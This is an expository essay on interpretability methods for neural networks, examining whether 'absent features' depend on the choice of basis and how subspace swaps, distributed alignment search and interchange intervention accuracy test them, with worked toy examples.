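# Testing whether an absent feature matters: subspace interventions, distributed alignment search and the choice of basis

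## Absent features and why the choice of basis matters

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Interpretability research tries to explain those steps in terms a person can follow. Most of its explanations cite something present, such as a snout in a photograph that the network labels "dog", but some cite something missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *What is Missing?* that a network can separate Irish setters from Sussex spaniels partly by the lack of spaniel features. However, whether a feature counts as absent can depend on how the person explaining the network writes down its internal state, and an absence that depends on notation seems a poor candidate for a cause.

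In causation by absence, an effect occurs because something did not happen or was not there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example of Anna, who fails to water her plant. The plant dies, but with water it would have lived. Philosophers dispute whether such absences are real causes and, if they are, why Anna's failure counts and a stranger's does not. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides a counterpart in a language model. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs "entails" if the premise makes the hypothesis true and "neutral" if it does not. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". If "not" is added to both sentences, the entailment fails, because a man who is not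 talking to someone in a taxi may be talking to someone in another kind of car. So it is natural to explain the model's "entails" output for the original pair by the absence of "not".

### Hidden states and ways of writing them down

At each layer, a network computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each word or piece of a word in a text. This vector is the hidden state at that layer and position. BERT, the model in the negation example, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, while hidden states in large models can have tens of thousands. Each number is the activation of one neuron.

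A hidden state of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space with one axis for each neuron. A basis is a choice of axes, and the individual neurons are one possible choice. Any other direction can also be an axis. The activation of a state h along a vector v of length one is the inner product v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …, which equals a single neuron's activation when v has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat part of the space that passes through the origin.

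Researchers look beyond the neuron axes because a concept is usually spread over many neurons, and each neuron is usually involved in many concepts. A popular alternative is a dictionary of directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the hidden states of the large one. In *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025), an encoder turns the hidden state h into a new and usually much longer list z = σ(Wᵀh + bₑ), and a decoder approximately rebuilds the hidden state as Dz + b. Each column of D is a direction, and the corresponding entry of z gives its strength in the current hidden state. A column and its entry together make up one dictionary feature.

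The function σ sets most of the entries to zero, and the choice of σ determines which ones. Plain ReLU zeroes every negative score. JumpReLU zeroes every score below a threshold θ and leaves the rest unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the others, so a feature can drop out with no change in its own score because another feature's score has risen above it. Zhu and colleagues treat θ and k as design choices.

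The hidden states also do not determine a unique dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, warns against taking a sparse autoencoder to reveal "the" feature basis. Strictly speaking, a dictionary with more directions than the state has dimensions is not a basis at all. The zero point also depends on the dictionary, because the decoder returns b when every entry of z is zero, and b need not be the zero vector.

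### Causal models

To ask whether an absence made a difference, one needs a way of writing causes down. The usual one is a causal model, which consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for each variable that fixes its value from the values of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill:

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

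Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The variable Igniter is 1 if somebody presses the igniter and 0 if nobody does. When it is 0, there is no flame and the meat stays raw. The model therefore represents the absence of a press as a value of the variable, just as it represents a press.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally determines it and leaving all the other rules in place. Suppose the gas is on high (3), the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill, so the meat comes out well done. If an intervention sets Flame to 1, the meat comes out rare, while the gas level stays at 3.

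A neural network is already a causal model. Its variables are its activations, and its weights fix the rules. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that, in that sense, people already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but nobody can follow them. Researchers therefore propose a second, much simpler causal model of what the network computes, whose variables are called high-level variables. For the sentence task, there are two between input and output. One is whether the changed word in the premise entails the changed word in the hypothesis (as "taxi" entails "car"), and the other is whether the sentences contain a negation. The answer follows the relation between the words, reversed if there is a negation. "No negation" is the absent value of the negation variable, the value it takes when the condition does not hold.

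### Three things called absence

The term "absent feature" can mean three different things. It may mean a condition missing from the text, as when a sentence has no "not" in it, which a reader can check without examining the network.

Calling a feature absent may mean that a high-level variable has its absent value. This is a claim about what the network computed, which may not match the text. A network might fail to register a "not" buried in a long sentence, or treat "hardly" as though it were a "not". An experimenter can also force the variable to "no negation" halfway through a run on a sentence that contains a "not".

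"Absent feature" may also mean a silent unit, which is a neuron, direction or dictionary feature whose activation is at or near zero. Calling a feature absent in this sense is a claim about a number in one particular description of the hidden state.

An active unit can encode a concept's absence, so inactivity is a poor guide to absence. Hesse and colleagues define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs a negative connection from whatever detects the concept, plus a source of positive input, which may be another concept or a constant. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to sort images by whether they contain a green pixel, and its "no green pixel" output was positive on images without one and negative on images with one.

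Hesse and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activate it most and pasted the image patch that activates it least into a corner of each. In VGG19, the mean activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94. A random patch, which disturbs the photograph about as much, lowered it only to 2.68. This comparison is good evidence that particular image content suppresses these units, but they offer only a first, qualitative look at how much the final label depends on the absence of that content.

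### One state, several descriptions

A network with two neurons is enough to show how far silence depends on the description. Geiger, Wu and colleagues built one that answers True if two conditions both hold. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 or 0 according to whether each condition holds. The weights rotate this pair by 20 degrees:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and the network answers True if it is above zero. Turning the axes to undo the rotation gives the same hidden state new coordinates, y₁ and y₂, which equal x₁ and x₂. The table covers the four inputs. Its last two columns show two dictionary-style units that score the hidden state along the first neuron's axis, in opposite directions, and set negative scores to zero.

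| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | y₁ | max(h₁, 0) | max(−h₁, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

When the input is (0, 1), the network answers False, and the obvious explanation is that the first condition is absent. The rotated axes fit this explanation, because y₁ is 0. In the neuron axes, however, both units are active, the first at −0.34. The network is the same in both descriptions. One can even build the rotated axes into it by making the last step 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ − 1.8, which leaves all four outputs unchanged.

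On the first neuron's axis, the unit max(h₁, 0) is active exactly when the first condition holds, so an investigator would label it "first condition" and report it absent on (0, 1). If we keep the axis but flip its sign, the unit becomes max(−h₁, 0), which has activation 0.34 on (0, 1) and zero on the other three inputs. A fair label for it would be "second condition without the first". The answer False on (0, 1) is then explained by a present feature instead of an absent one.

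A threshold causes a similar problem. On the input (1, 1), both conditions hold and the unit max(h₁, 0) is 0.60. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.7 sets this unit to zero, so the "first condition" feature is absent even though the input satisfies the first condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 restores the feature.

The sign problem arises in real dictionaries because most of them allow no negative entries. A contrast such as male and female, which might lie along one line in opposite directions, then needs two features that are never active together. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as splitting a single coherent direction into mutually exclusive units. Zhu and colleagues propose keeping the entries with the largest absolute values instead, and they show a feature that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". In a non-negative dictionary, a female feature can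 be absent from a sentence about a man, whereas theirs has no separate female feature that could be absent. In their tests on four language models, the signed dictionary reconstructed hidden states more accurately at most levels of sparsity. This is a reason to prefer it as a compact description, but it hardly shows that the model never relied on an absence.

Making a coordinate zero takes a carefully chosen rotation in two dimensions, but it is easy in 768. The directions orthogonal to any nonzero hidden state form a 767-dimensional subspace, and the state's activation along each of them is exactly zero. Other rotations leave the same state with no zero coordinates.

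### Neurons, models and interventions

There is some reason to use the neurons as the basis, since they are the axes on which engineers built the network. *AERO* (2024) explains that a function such as ReLU makes these axes special in a way that purely linear layers do not, because it acts on each neuron separately. If a ReLU neuron's incoming sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero, regardless of which dictionary we use to describe the activations.

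But much work on language models concerns the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result, and no such function acts on the total itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. *ARO* (2026) shows that this holds exactly in models that normalize with RMSNorm, provided the same rotation applies throughout the network. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms numerically that a rotation changes the model's function if the weights don't compensate for it.

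Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that individual axes have special significance in trained transformers, and tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm. But even if an axis is special, a value of zero on it need not mean that a feature is absent.

Another reply is to accept that whether an absent feature matters depends on the choice of basis. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl point out that one event can cause another in one causal model but not in a closely related one. They welcome this because it shifts the debate to which model better represents the world. For a network, settling that debate still requires evidence, and a list of silent units can't provide it because the list changes with the basis.

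Interventions look more promising because they test what a part of the state does, but intervening does not by itself remove the dependence on a basis. On the input (0, 1), setting the first neuron to 0.60, its value on (1, 1), where the first condition holds, raises the output to −0.26. The answer is still False, as if the absence of the first condition had made no difference. Setting y₁ to 1 instead, again its value on (1, 1), gives an output of 0.08, which is True. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call the negative result on the neuron axes spurious because the choice of those axes was arbitrary. But replacing part of a hidden state requires specifying which part. Their method searches for that part, then copies it from one run into another. Can such an intervention settle whether an absence mattered without anyone choosing a basis first?

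## How swapping a subspace installs an absent value

An interchange intervention, or swap, copies part of a hidden state from one run of the network into another. The experimenter alters the run on the base input, and the run on the source input supplies the replacement. To install an absent value, the experimenter picks a base input where the condition holds and a source input where it does not, then copies only the part of the hidden state thought to carry the condition. The network finishes the base run, and its output should match what the high-level model gives with the condition switched off. The source run supplies the value for "absent", so the experimenter does not have to choose one.

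In the sentence task, the base input could have the premise "The people are not playing sitars" and the hypothesis "The people are not playing instruments". The right answer is "neutral", since people who aren't playing sitars may be playing drums. The source input could have the premise "A man is talking to someone in a car" and the hypothesis "A man is talking to someone in a taxi". This input contains no negation, and the right answer is also "neutral", since the car may not be a taxi.

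In the high-level model, the base input has two values: "sitars" entails "instruments", and there is a negation. If an intervention replaces the second value with the source's "no negation", the model outputs "entails". A successful swap must therefore produce an answer that neither the base run nor the source run gave. Copying the entire hidden state (whole-state patching) doesn't achieve this, because it also copies the source's word relation, and the high-level model outputs "neutral" for that relation without negation.

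### The steps of a swap

A swap on a subspace goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the source input and record the hidden state h_s at a chosen layer and position.
2. Run it on the base input as far as the same place, which gives the hidden state h_b.
3. Multiply both states by a rotation matrix R, which rewrites them in new coordinates.
4. Replace some of the base state's new coordinates with the source state's.
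5. Undo the rotation and let the network finish the base run from the altered state.
6. In the high-level model, set the variable to the value it has for the source input, keep everything else from the base input, and check whether the two outputs agree.

Steps 3 to 5 reduce to a short formula. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for each coordinate to keep. The altered state is

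h′ = Rᵀ[(I − D)Rh_b + DRh_s]

A rotation matrix satisfies RᵀR = I, so this simplifies to

h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b), with P = RᵀDR

P is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace. It keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and removes the part at right angles to it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, write the swap in this second form, which takes the difference between the two states and adds only the part that lies in the subspace. The swap does nothing if P is zero and is whole-state patching if P is the identity matrix.

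A high-level model with two variables needs two subspaces, and each can have its own source input. The subspaces are orthogonal, so swapping the coordinates in one leaves those in the other unchanged. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, justifies orthogonality on the grounds that the variables are independent, but it is an assumption about how the network stores them. Two variables can vary independently in the inputs while the network stores them along directions that are not orthogonal.

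### Swaps in the conjunction network

The conjunction network is the two-neuron network from the previous section, with output h₁ + h₂ − 1.8. In the high-level model, swapping the first condition takes its value from the source and keeps the second condition's value from the base. The answer should be True if both values are 1.

Suppose an investigator guesses that the first neuron carries the first condition. With base (1, 1) and source (0, 1), copying that neuron from the source changes the state from (0.60, 1.28) to (−0.34, 1.28). The output is −0.86, which means False, as predicted. Exchanging the two inputs gives the neuron intervention that failed in the previous section. Its output is −0.26, which also means False, but the prediction is True. The first neuron therefore passes the test only when the swap installs the condition's absence.

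The right subspace is the line through (0.94, 0.34), which is the first axis after the rotation. The projection onto it is

P = [0.88 0.32; 0.32 0.12]

where the semicolon separates the rows. With base (1, 1) and source (0, 1), the difference h_s − h_b is (−0.94, −0.34). It lies entirely on the line, so the swap adds all of it and the state becomes (−0.34, 0.94). The output is −1.20, which is False. The opposite direction is the intervention on y₁ from the previous section, which gave +0.08, or True. Both answers are right.

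The table gives the outputs for the four pairs where the predicted answer differs from the base input's own answer.

| Base | Source | Predicted answer | Swap of first neuron | Swap of first rotated coordinate | Whole-state patching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | False | −0.86 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | False | −0.52 | −1.20 | −1.80 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | True | −0.26 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
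| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | True | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.52 |

The sources in the last two rows have the same value for the first condition, but the neuron swap gives different answers for them. This is because h₁ equals 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, so copying the neuron also copies some of the source's second condition. This also changes the outputs in the first two rows, which are −0.86 and −0.52 instead of −1.20, but not by enough to change the answer. The rotated swap gives the same output for any two sources that have the same value for the first condition.

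The last row resembles the sentence example. The network answers False for each input on its own, but the rotated swap makes it answer True by combining the first condition of one input with the second condition of the other.

### How distributed alignment search finds the subspace

Researchers can read the rotation off the weights of the conjunction network, but they have to search for it in a trained language model. They look for an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the hidden state so that each high-level variable has its own coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, normally uses a rotation as the alignment map and learns it by gradient descent.

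Before the search starts, the experimenter must supply a layer and position, the number of dimensions k for each variable, a high-level model, and a list of training examples. Each example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, the variable or variables to swap, and the answer that the high-level model gives after the swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) contrasts DAS with its own method by pointing to the last two requirements, an executable high-level model and pairs with known answers. For the sentence task with both variables, Geiger and colleagues made 24,000 training examples and 1,920 test examples. Some swapped one variable, and others swapped both, taking each from a different source.

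Training starts from an initial rotation R. For each example, DAS performs the swap and measures the probability p that the network assigns to the predicted answer. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single right answer is −log p, so it falls from 0.69 when p is 0.5 to 0.11 when p is 0.9. Gradient descent changes R to lower the average loss over the examples. The network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen, so the search can only change which part of the state the swap copies. Geiger and colleagues ran the search from three random seeds and kept the best result, because gradient descent can get stuck in a rotation that is only locally the best.

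The matrix R has to stay orthogonal during training, meaning that its axes keep length one and stay at right angles. Otherwise it could stretch the state as well as rotate it. Geiger and colleagues mention that an invertible non-linear map is also possible in principle but harder to find in practice.

A full rotation of a 512-dimensional state is a 512 × 512 matrix, which has about 262,000 numbers. But the swap depends on R only through P, and a k-dimensional subspace is defined by just k perpendicular directions. If these are the columns of a matrix Q, then P = QQᵀ. For a plane in 512 dimensions, only 512 × 2 = 1,024 numbers have to be learned. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, uses DAS in this reduced form.

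Choosing k is awkward. If k is too small, the swap leaves behind part of what carries the variable, and if k is too large, it may bring along other information. For a state of 1,024 numbers, a complete search would mean running DAS 1,024 times. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, therefore developed Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation. Each variable gets a block of neighbouring rotated coordinates, and the ends of the block are adjustable numbers. The weight of coordinate i in the swap is

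Mᵢ = sigmoid((i − left end)/β) × sigmoid((right end − i)/β)

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The new value of the coordinate is a mixture, (1 − Mᵢ) times the base's value plus Mᵢ times the source's. These soft edges make it possible to train the ends of the block by gradient descent, which could not adjust a whole number directly.

The temperature β controls how soft the edges are. If β is 10, a coordinate ten places inside the right end and far from the left one has a weight of 0.73, so the swap copies about three quarters of the difference. If β is 1, its weight is almost exactly 1. Boundless DAS lowers β during training and then rounds every weight to 0 or 1, so the evaluation uses an ordinary swap. When the search finds nothing useful, the block can shrink until it is empty, and the swap then copies nothing. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses learned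 masks of this kind to study how language models handle pronouns.

### Zeroing, averaging and erasing

Researchers have several other ways to remove information from a hidden state, but these don't always make a feature absent. The simplest is to set a coordinate to zero. In the conjunction network, this works perfectly on the first rotated coordinate, y₁, but only because y₁ happens to be zero when the first condition fails.

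A small change to the network removes this coincidence. Adding a constant −2 to the first neuron shifts every hidden state by (−2, 0), and changing the bias in the last step from −1.8 to +0.2 cancels the effect of that shift, so every input gets the same output as before. But the first rotated coordinate is now −0.88 when the first condition holds and −1.88 when it does not. For the input (1, 1), setting this coordinate to zero moves it away from the absent value and gives an output of about +1.21, which is True. With the coordinate set to zero, the shifted network outputs True on all four inputs, while the original network outputs False on all four.

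The shift doesn't change the result of the swap. With base (1, 1) and source (0, 1), the swap replaces −0.88 with −1.88 and gives −1.20, as it did before. This is because the formula contains only the difference h_s − h_b, in which any constant added to both states cancels.

Practitioners know that zero is a doubtful replacement value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise that a zero activation has no special meaning. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as arbitrary to the network and repeats its main experiments with average activations. But *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that researchers often don't state the replacement value, even though the outcome depends on it.

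Replacing a value with its average avoids the problem with zero, because the average moves along with any shift. But the average depends on which inputs go into it. If the four inputs of the conjunction network are equally common, the average of y₁ is 0.5, a value that no input produces. Setting y₁ to 0.5 for (1, 1) gives an output of −0.56, which is False. If more than about 94% of the reference inputs satisfy the first condition, the average is so close to 1 that the answer stays True, and the condition appears not to matter. If none of them satisfies it, the average is 0, and the replacement installs the absent value exactly. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the general point that averaging deletes the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserves whatever is constant across them.

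In resample ablation, researchers instead take the replacement from another input, often one drawn at random. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that this differs from inserting the average activation, because it averages the effects of real activations, not the activations themselves. For (1, 1) in the conjunction network, half of the random draws leave y₁ at 1 and the answer True, while the other half set y₁ to 0 and make the answer False. The mean output is −0.56, the same as with the average activation, but the network answers True half the time instead of never. A swap that installs an absence is a resample whose source input must have the absent value.

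Concept erasure goes further and tries to remove every trace of a concept. One method, LEACE, removes everything that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept. *LEACE* (2023) reports a test that erased part of speech from BERT. This worsened the model's word predictions only mildly up to layer 8, and most at layer 11. The result is useful evidence about where BERT relies on part of speech, but it can hardly be evidence about an absence, since every word has a part of speech.

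Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *LIBERTy* while comparing methods for explaining language models. They applied LEACE to medical self-reports, where a symptom such as fever can be absent, but not to concepts such as gender and occupation. Changing one gender to another involves no absent value, so erasure is ill-defined in such cases. Even for fever, erasing the concept is different from installing its absence. Erasure prevents a linear classifier from using the state to detect whether the patient has a fever, whereas a successful swap gives the state the same fever value as the state for a patient without one.

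In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues make the distinction between erasing and swapping precise by writing down the high-level model that an erasure experiment tests. That model has a variable for whether the experimenter has erased the concept, but none for the concept itself. They conclude that an erasure experiment can show that a network uses a concept, but not how. The model for a swap experiment includes the concept as a variable and makes a prediction for each of its values.

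The two operations are easy to compare when they act on the same direction. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on a cue in the prompt, a sentence reporting that an expert chose a certain wrong option. For a direction v of length one, the two interventions are

erase: h′ = h − (v·h)v

replace: h′ = h + (v·h_s − v·h)v

where h_s comes from the same question with a cue that names a different wrong option. The first sets the component along v to zero, while the second gives it a value that the network really computed. Eftekharizadeh evaluates the two separately and does not let one stand in for the other. This seems right, since they coincide only if v·h_s is zero.

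### What interchange intervention accuracy counts

Researchers usually summarize a set of swaps by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts. The conjunction network has four possible base inputs and four possible source inputs, making 16 pairs. The rotated swap produces the predicted output for all 16, so its IIA is 100%. The neuron swap fails only for base (0, 1) with source (1, 1), so its IIA is 15/16, or about 94%.

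The wrong subspace's score of 94% is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because a swap that does nothing would score 75%. With such a swap, the network gives its ordinary answer to the base input. If the base's second condition fails, the predicted and ordinary answers are both False whatever the source, which gives 8 correct pairs. If the second condition holds, the ordinary answer is correct whenever the base and source have the same value for the first condition, which gives 4 more, for a total of 12 out of 16.

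This floor depends on the task and the pairs. In the sentence task, changing the negation variable always reverses the predicted answer. An intervention that does nothing is therefore right exactly when the base and source agree about negation, which is half the time if half the inputs contain a negation. Wu and colleagues estimated a related baseline by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. They tested four high-level models of how the language model Alpaca checks whether a price lies in a given range. The baseline IIA was about 0.50 for two of the models and about 0.60 for the other two, and they attribute the higher figure to how often the swap changes the label. An IIA of 0.70 would be less impressive for the models with the 0.60 baseline.

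A pair whose base and source are the same input cannot test the subspace, because h_s − h_b is zero and the swap changes nothing, whichever subspace is chosen. Geiger and colleagues observe in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA restricted to such pairs is the network's ordinary accuracy on the task.

One remedy is to keep only the pairs where the predicted answer differs from the base's own. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) does this, so that a swap with no effect scores zero. In the conjunction network, this filter leaves the four pairs in the table of outputs above. The neuron swap gets three right, and the rotated swap gets all four. But the discarded pairs are useful for detecting swaps that change too much. A swap that reversed every answer would score 100% on the four remaining pairs and get all 12 others wrong.

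### Four scores instead of one

Keeping all the pairs and splitting them by the variable's value in the base and in the source is more informative. This gives four cells. In two, the values agree and the answer should stay the same. In the other two, the values differ, and the swap installs the absence in one and the presence in the other. The table shows the four cells for the first condition of the conjunction network, with the base's value before the arrow and the source's value after it.

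| Swap | absent → absent | absent → present | present → absent | present → present | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing copied | 4/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 | 12/16 |
| Answer forced to False | 4/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 | 12/16 |
| Whole state | 4/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 | 12/16 |
| First neuron | 4/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 15/16 |
| First rotated coordinate | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 16/16 |

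The first three rows all have an IIA of 75%, and none of these operations isolates the first condition, yet two of them score perfectly on installing its absence. A conjunction is false whenever one of its conditions fails, so anything that pushes the network towards False, including plain damage, looks like a successful removal of the first condition. Installing the presence is more demanding here, because the network must answer True if the base's second condition holds and False if it doesn't. For a network that computes "or" instead of "and", installing the absence is more demanding.

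Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for larger circuits. Suppose a component C is active only if A and B both are. Copying A's inactive state into a run where all three are active switches C off, so A appears important. Copying A's active state into a run where A and B are both inactive has no effect, because B is still inactive. They warn that these two kinds of copying often provide different evidence, the first about what is necessary to keep a behaviour and the second about what is sufficient to restore it.

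The two directions of a swap can also give very different results in language models. In one experiment in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, swaps carry the position of the chosen option from one multiple-choice question to another. When the source question had digits as option labels and the base question had the original labels, the answer moved to the source's position in 92.4–95.8% of pairs. When the base question had the digits, this happened in only 45.3–49.3%, although the model answered 95.0% of such questions correctly without a swap. These directions differ in their option labels, not in whether a feature is absent, but their average of roughly 70% would still be far from both results.

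Tanyel and Ayvaz build test sets that include each pair twice, the second time with base and source exchanged. This gives both directions equal weight, but the average still has to be split by direction. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) go further by calling two inputs interchangeable only if the swap succeeds in both directions. They then look for groups of inputs that are nearly all interchangeable with one another.

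One of their examples is a small language model trained to answer whether "(A and B) or C" is true. DAS found a subspace that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. It worked well mostly on inputs where "A and B" was false. On those inputs the answer is just the value of C, so a subspace that tracked only C could seem to carry the whole answer. Their criterion identifies the inputs where such failures occur, but when a pair of inputs fails, it does not record which direction of the swap went wrong.

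The direction of the swap matters when testing an absence. To test whether the network answers False on (0, 1) because the first condition is absent, the swap has to start from (0, 1) and install the presence. The neuron swap fails in this case, and an investigator who had only installed absences would not have detected the failure.

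## Which changes of coordinates leave the verdict unchanged

In the swap formula h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b), the investigator chooses only the two inputs and the projection P. The formula has no term for whether a unit is active or silent. A change of coordinates can therefore affect the verdict only by changing which projections are available.

Suppose we rewrite a network's hidden states in new coordinates and adjust the next layer so that every input still gives the same output. Two projections, one in each coordinate system, are partners if swapping the components they pick out gives the same output in both systems for every pair of inputs. If every projection in either system has a partner of the same dimension, the best IIA any subspace can reach is the same in both.

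### Changes that make no difference

The mildest change is to pick new axes inside the subspace. If k perpendicular directions that span it are the columns of Q, then P = QQᵀ. Turning these axes within the subspace replaces Q with QB, where B is a k × k rotation matrix, and

(QB)(QB)ᵀ = QBBᵀQᵀ = QQᵀ

The projection is the same matrix as before, so every swap is the same too. Flipping the sign of a direction v also changes nothing, since (−v)(−v)ᵀ = vvᵀ. So the sign flip that turned an absent feature into a present one in the conjunction network has no effect on a swap along that axis. (Exchanging the labels "present" and "absent" leaves it alone as well, so a swap cannot determine which of the two values is the absence.)

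Moving the origin makes no difference either, because the constant cancels, as it did in the shifted conjunction network.

Rotating the whole layer does change the projection. Let U be the rotation, so that each state h becomes Uh and the next layer begins by undoing U. The partner of P is UPUᵀ:

Uh_b + UPUᵀ(Uh_s − Uh_b) = U[h_b + P(h_s − h_b)] = Uh′

UPUᵀ is still an orthogonal projection, because it is symmetric and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. DAS can therefore express it. The same argument applies in reverse, using Uᵀ to go from the new coordinates to the old ones, so the best available subspace is equally good in both.

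This result holds for the best subspace, but not necessarily for the one a particular search finds, because searches in two rotated copies of a network could get stuck at different local optima.

### Stretching and shearing

An invertible matrix A can also stretch the hidden state h or shear it, as when a square is slanted into a parallelogram. If the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, replacing W with WA⁻¹ undoes this change too, because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh.

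*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) works this out for steering vectors, which experimenters add to a hidden state to change a model's behaviour. If v is a steering vector in the old coordinates, Av has exactly the same effect in the new ones. The partner of a swap is nearly as easy to find:

Ah_b + APA⁻¹(Ah_s − Ah_b) = Ah′

So P becomes APA⁻¹. This is still a projection, since applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, but it is usually not symmetric. When it isn't symmetric, it is an oblique projection, which standard DAS can't express.

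A swap has a problem that a steering vector doesn't, because it requires choosing both what to replace and what to hold fixed. A steering vector is one direction, and A turns it into another. *NObSP* (2026), which uses oblique projections to explain networks, calls the part to replace the target subspace and the part to hold fixed the reference subspace. An oblique projection moves a vector parallel to the reference subspace until it reaches the target, so it sends everything in the reference subspace to zero, even if the two subspaces are not at right angles. With an orthogonal projection, choosing the target also determines the reference, which has to be everything perpendicular to the target.

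For a single dimension, the difference is easy to write down. An oblique swap has the form

h′ = h_b + r(w·h_s − w·h_b), with w·r = 1

The vector w measures the variable, and the state moves along r. An orthogonal swap has to use the same unit vector for both, but the direction that best measures a variable need not be the one that changes it without disturbing anything else.

An orthogonal projection in sheared coordinates is an oblique projection in the original ones. Geiger and colleagues' general definition of a distributed interchange intervention allows oblique projections, since the alignment map can be any invertible function. However, their method restricts the map to rotations, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same. Learning just k perpendicular vectors is enough only because the intervention holds fixed the component perpendicular to all of them.

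Some stretches are harmless. For APA⁻¹ to be symmetric, it must equal (A⁻¹)ᵀPAᵀ. Multiplying both sides by Aᵀ on the left and A on the right gives the condition

AᵀAP = PAᵀA

The change of coordinates A must keep the subspace perpendicular to every vector that was perpendicular to it before. Every such A applies one invertible map within the subspace and another within its perpendicular complement, then rotates the whole space. A can therefore stretch the part being replaced or the part held fixed, but the two must stay perpendicular.

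### The example with 15 out of 16

A small example shows that tilting the coordinates can change the score. Let p be 1 if one condition holds and 0 otherwise, and define q the same way for a second condition. A network stores the state (p, q) and outputs True if p + q exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both conditions hold. Copying the first coordinate from one input's state into another's replaces only p, and the network then gives the predicted output for all 16 pairs of inputs.

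Now apply the shear

A = [1 1; 0 1]

which turns (p, q) into (p + q, q). To compensate, the next layer changes its weights from (1, 1) to (1, 0), so the network answers True if the first coordinate exceeds 1.5. It still gives the same answer to every input.

An orthogonal swap along a line at an angle θ to the first axis gives the predicted answer for 15 of the 16 pairs when θ = −40°. The table shows the first coordinate after the swap for the four pairs where the predicted answer differs from the answer for the base input.

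| Base (p, q) | Source (p, q) | Predicted answer | Orthogonal swap at −40° | Oblique swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | False | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | False | 1.32 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | True | 1.59 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | True | 1.49 | 2 |

The orthogonal swap fails in the last row, where 1.49 falls just short of the threshold. A different angle won't help. In the sheared coordinates, the base state is (1, 1) and the source state is (1, 0), so the difference between them is (0, −1). The swap has to raise the first coordinate even though both states have the same one. Along a line at angle θ, it changes the first coordinate by

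−sin θ cos θ = −½ sin 2θ

This has a maximum of 0.5, at −45°, so the first coordinate can reach 1.5 but not exceed it. Any angle strictly between −45° and −22.5° gets the other 15 pairs right, so 15 out of 16 is the best score for an orthogonal swap of one dimension. Copying nothing or the whole state gets 12 right.

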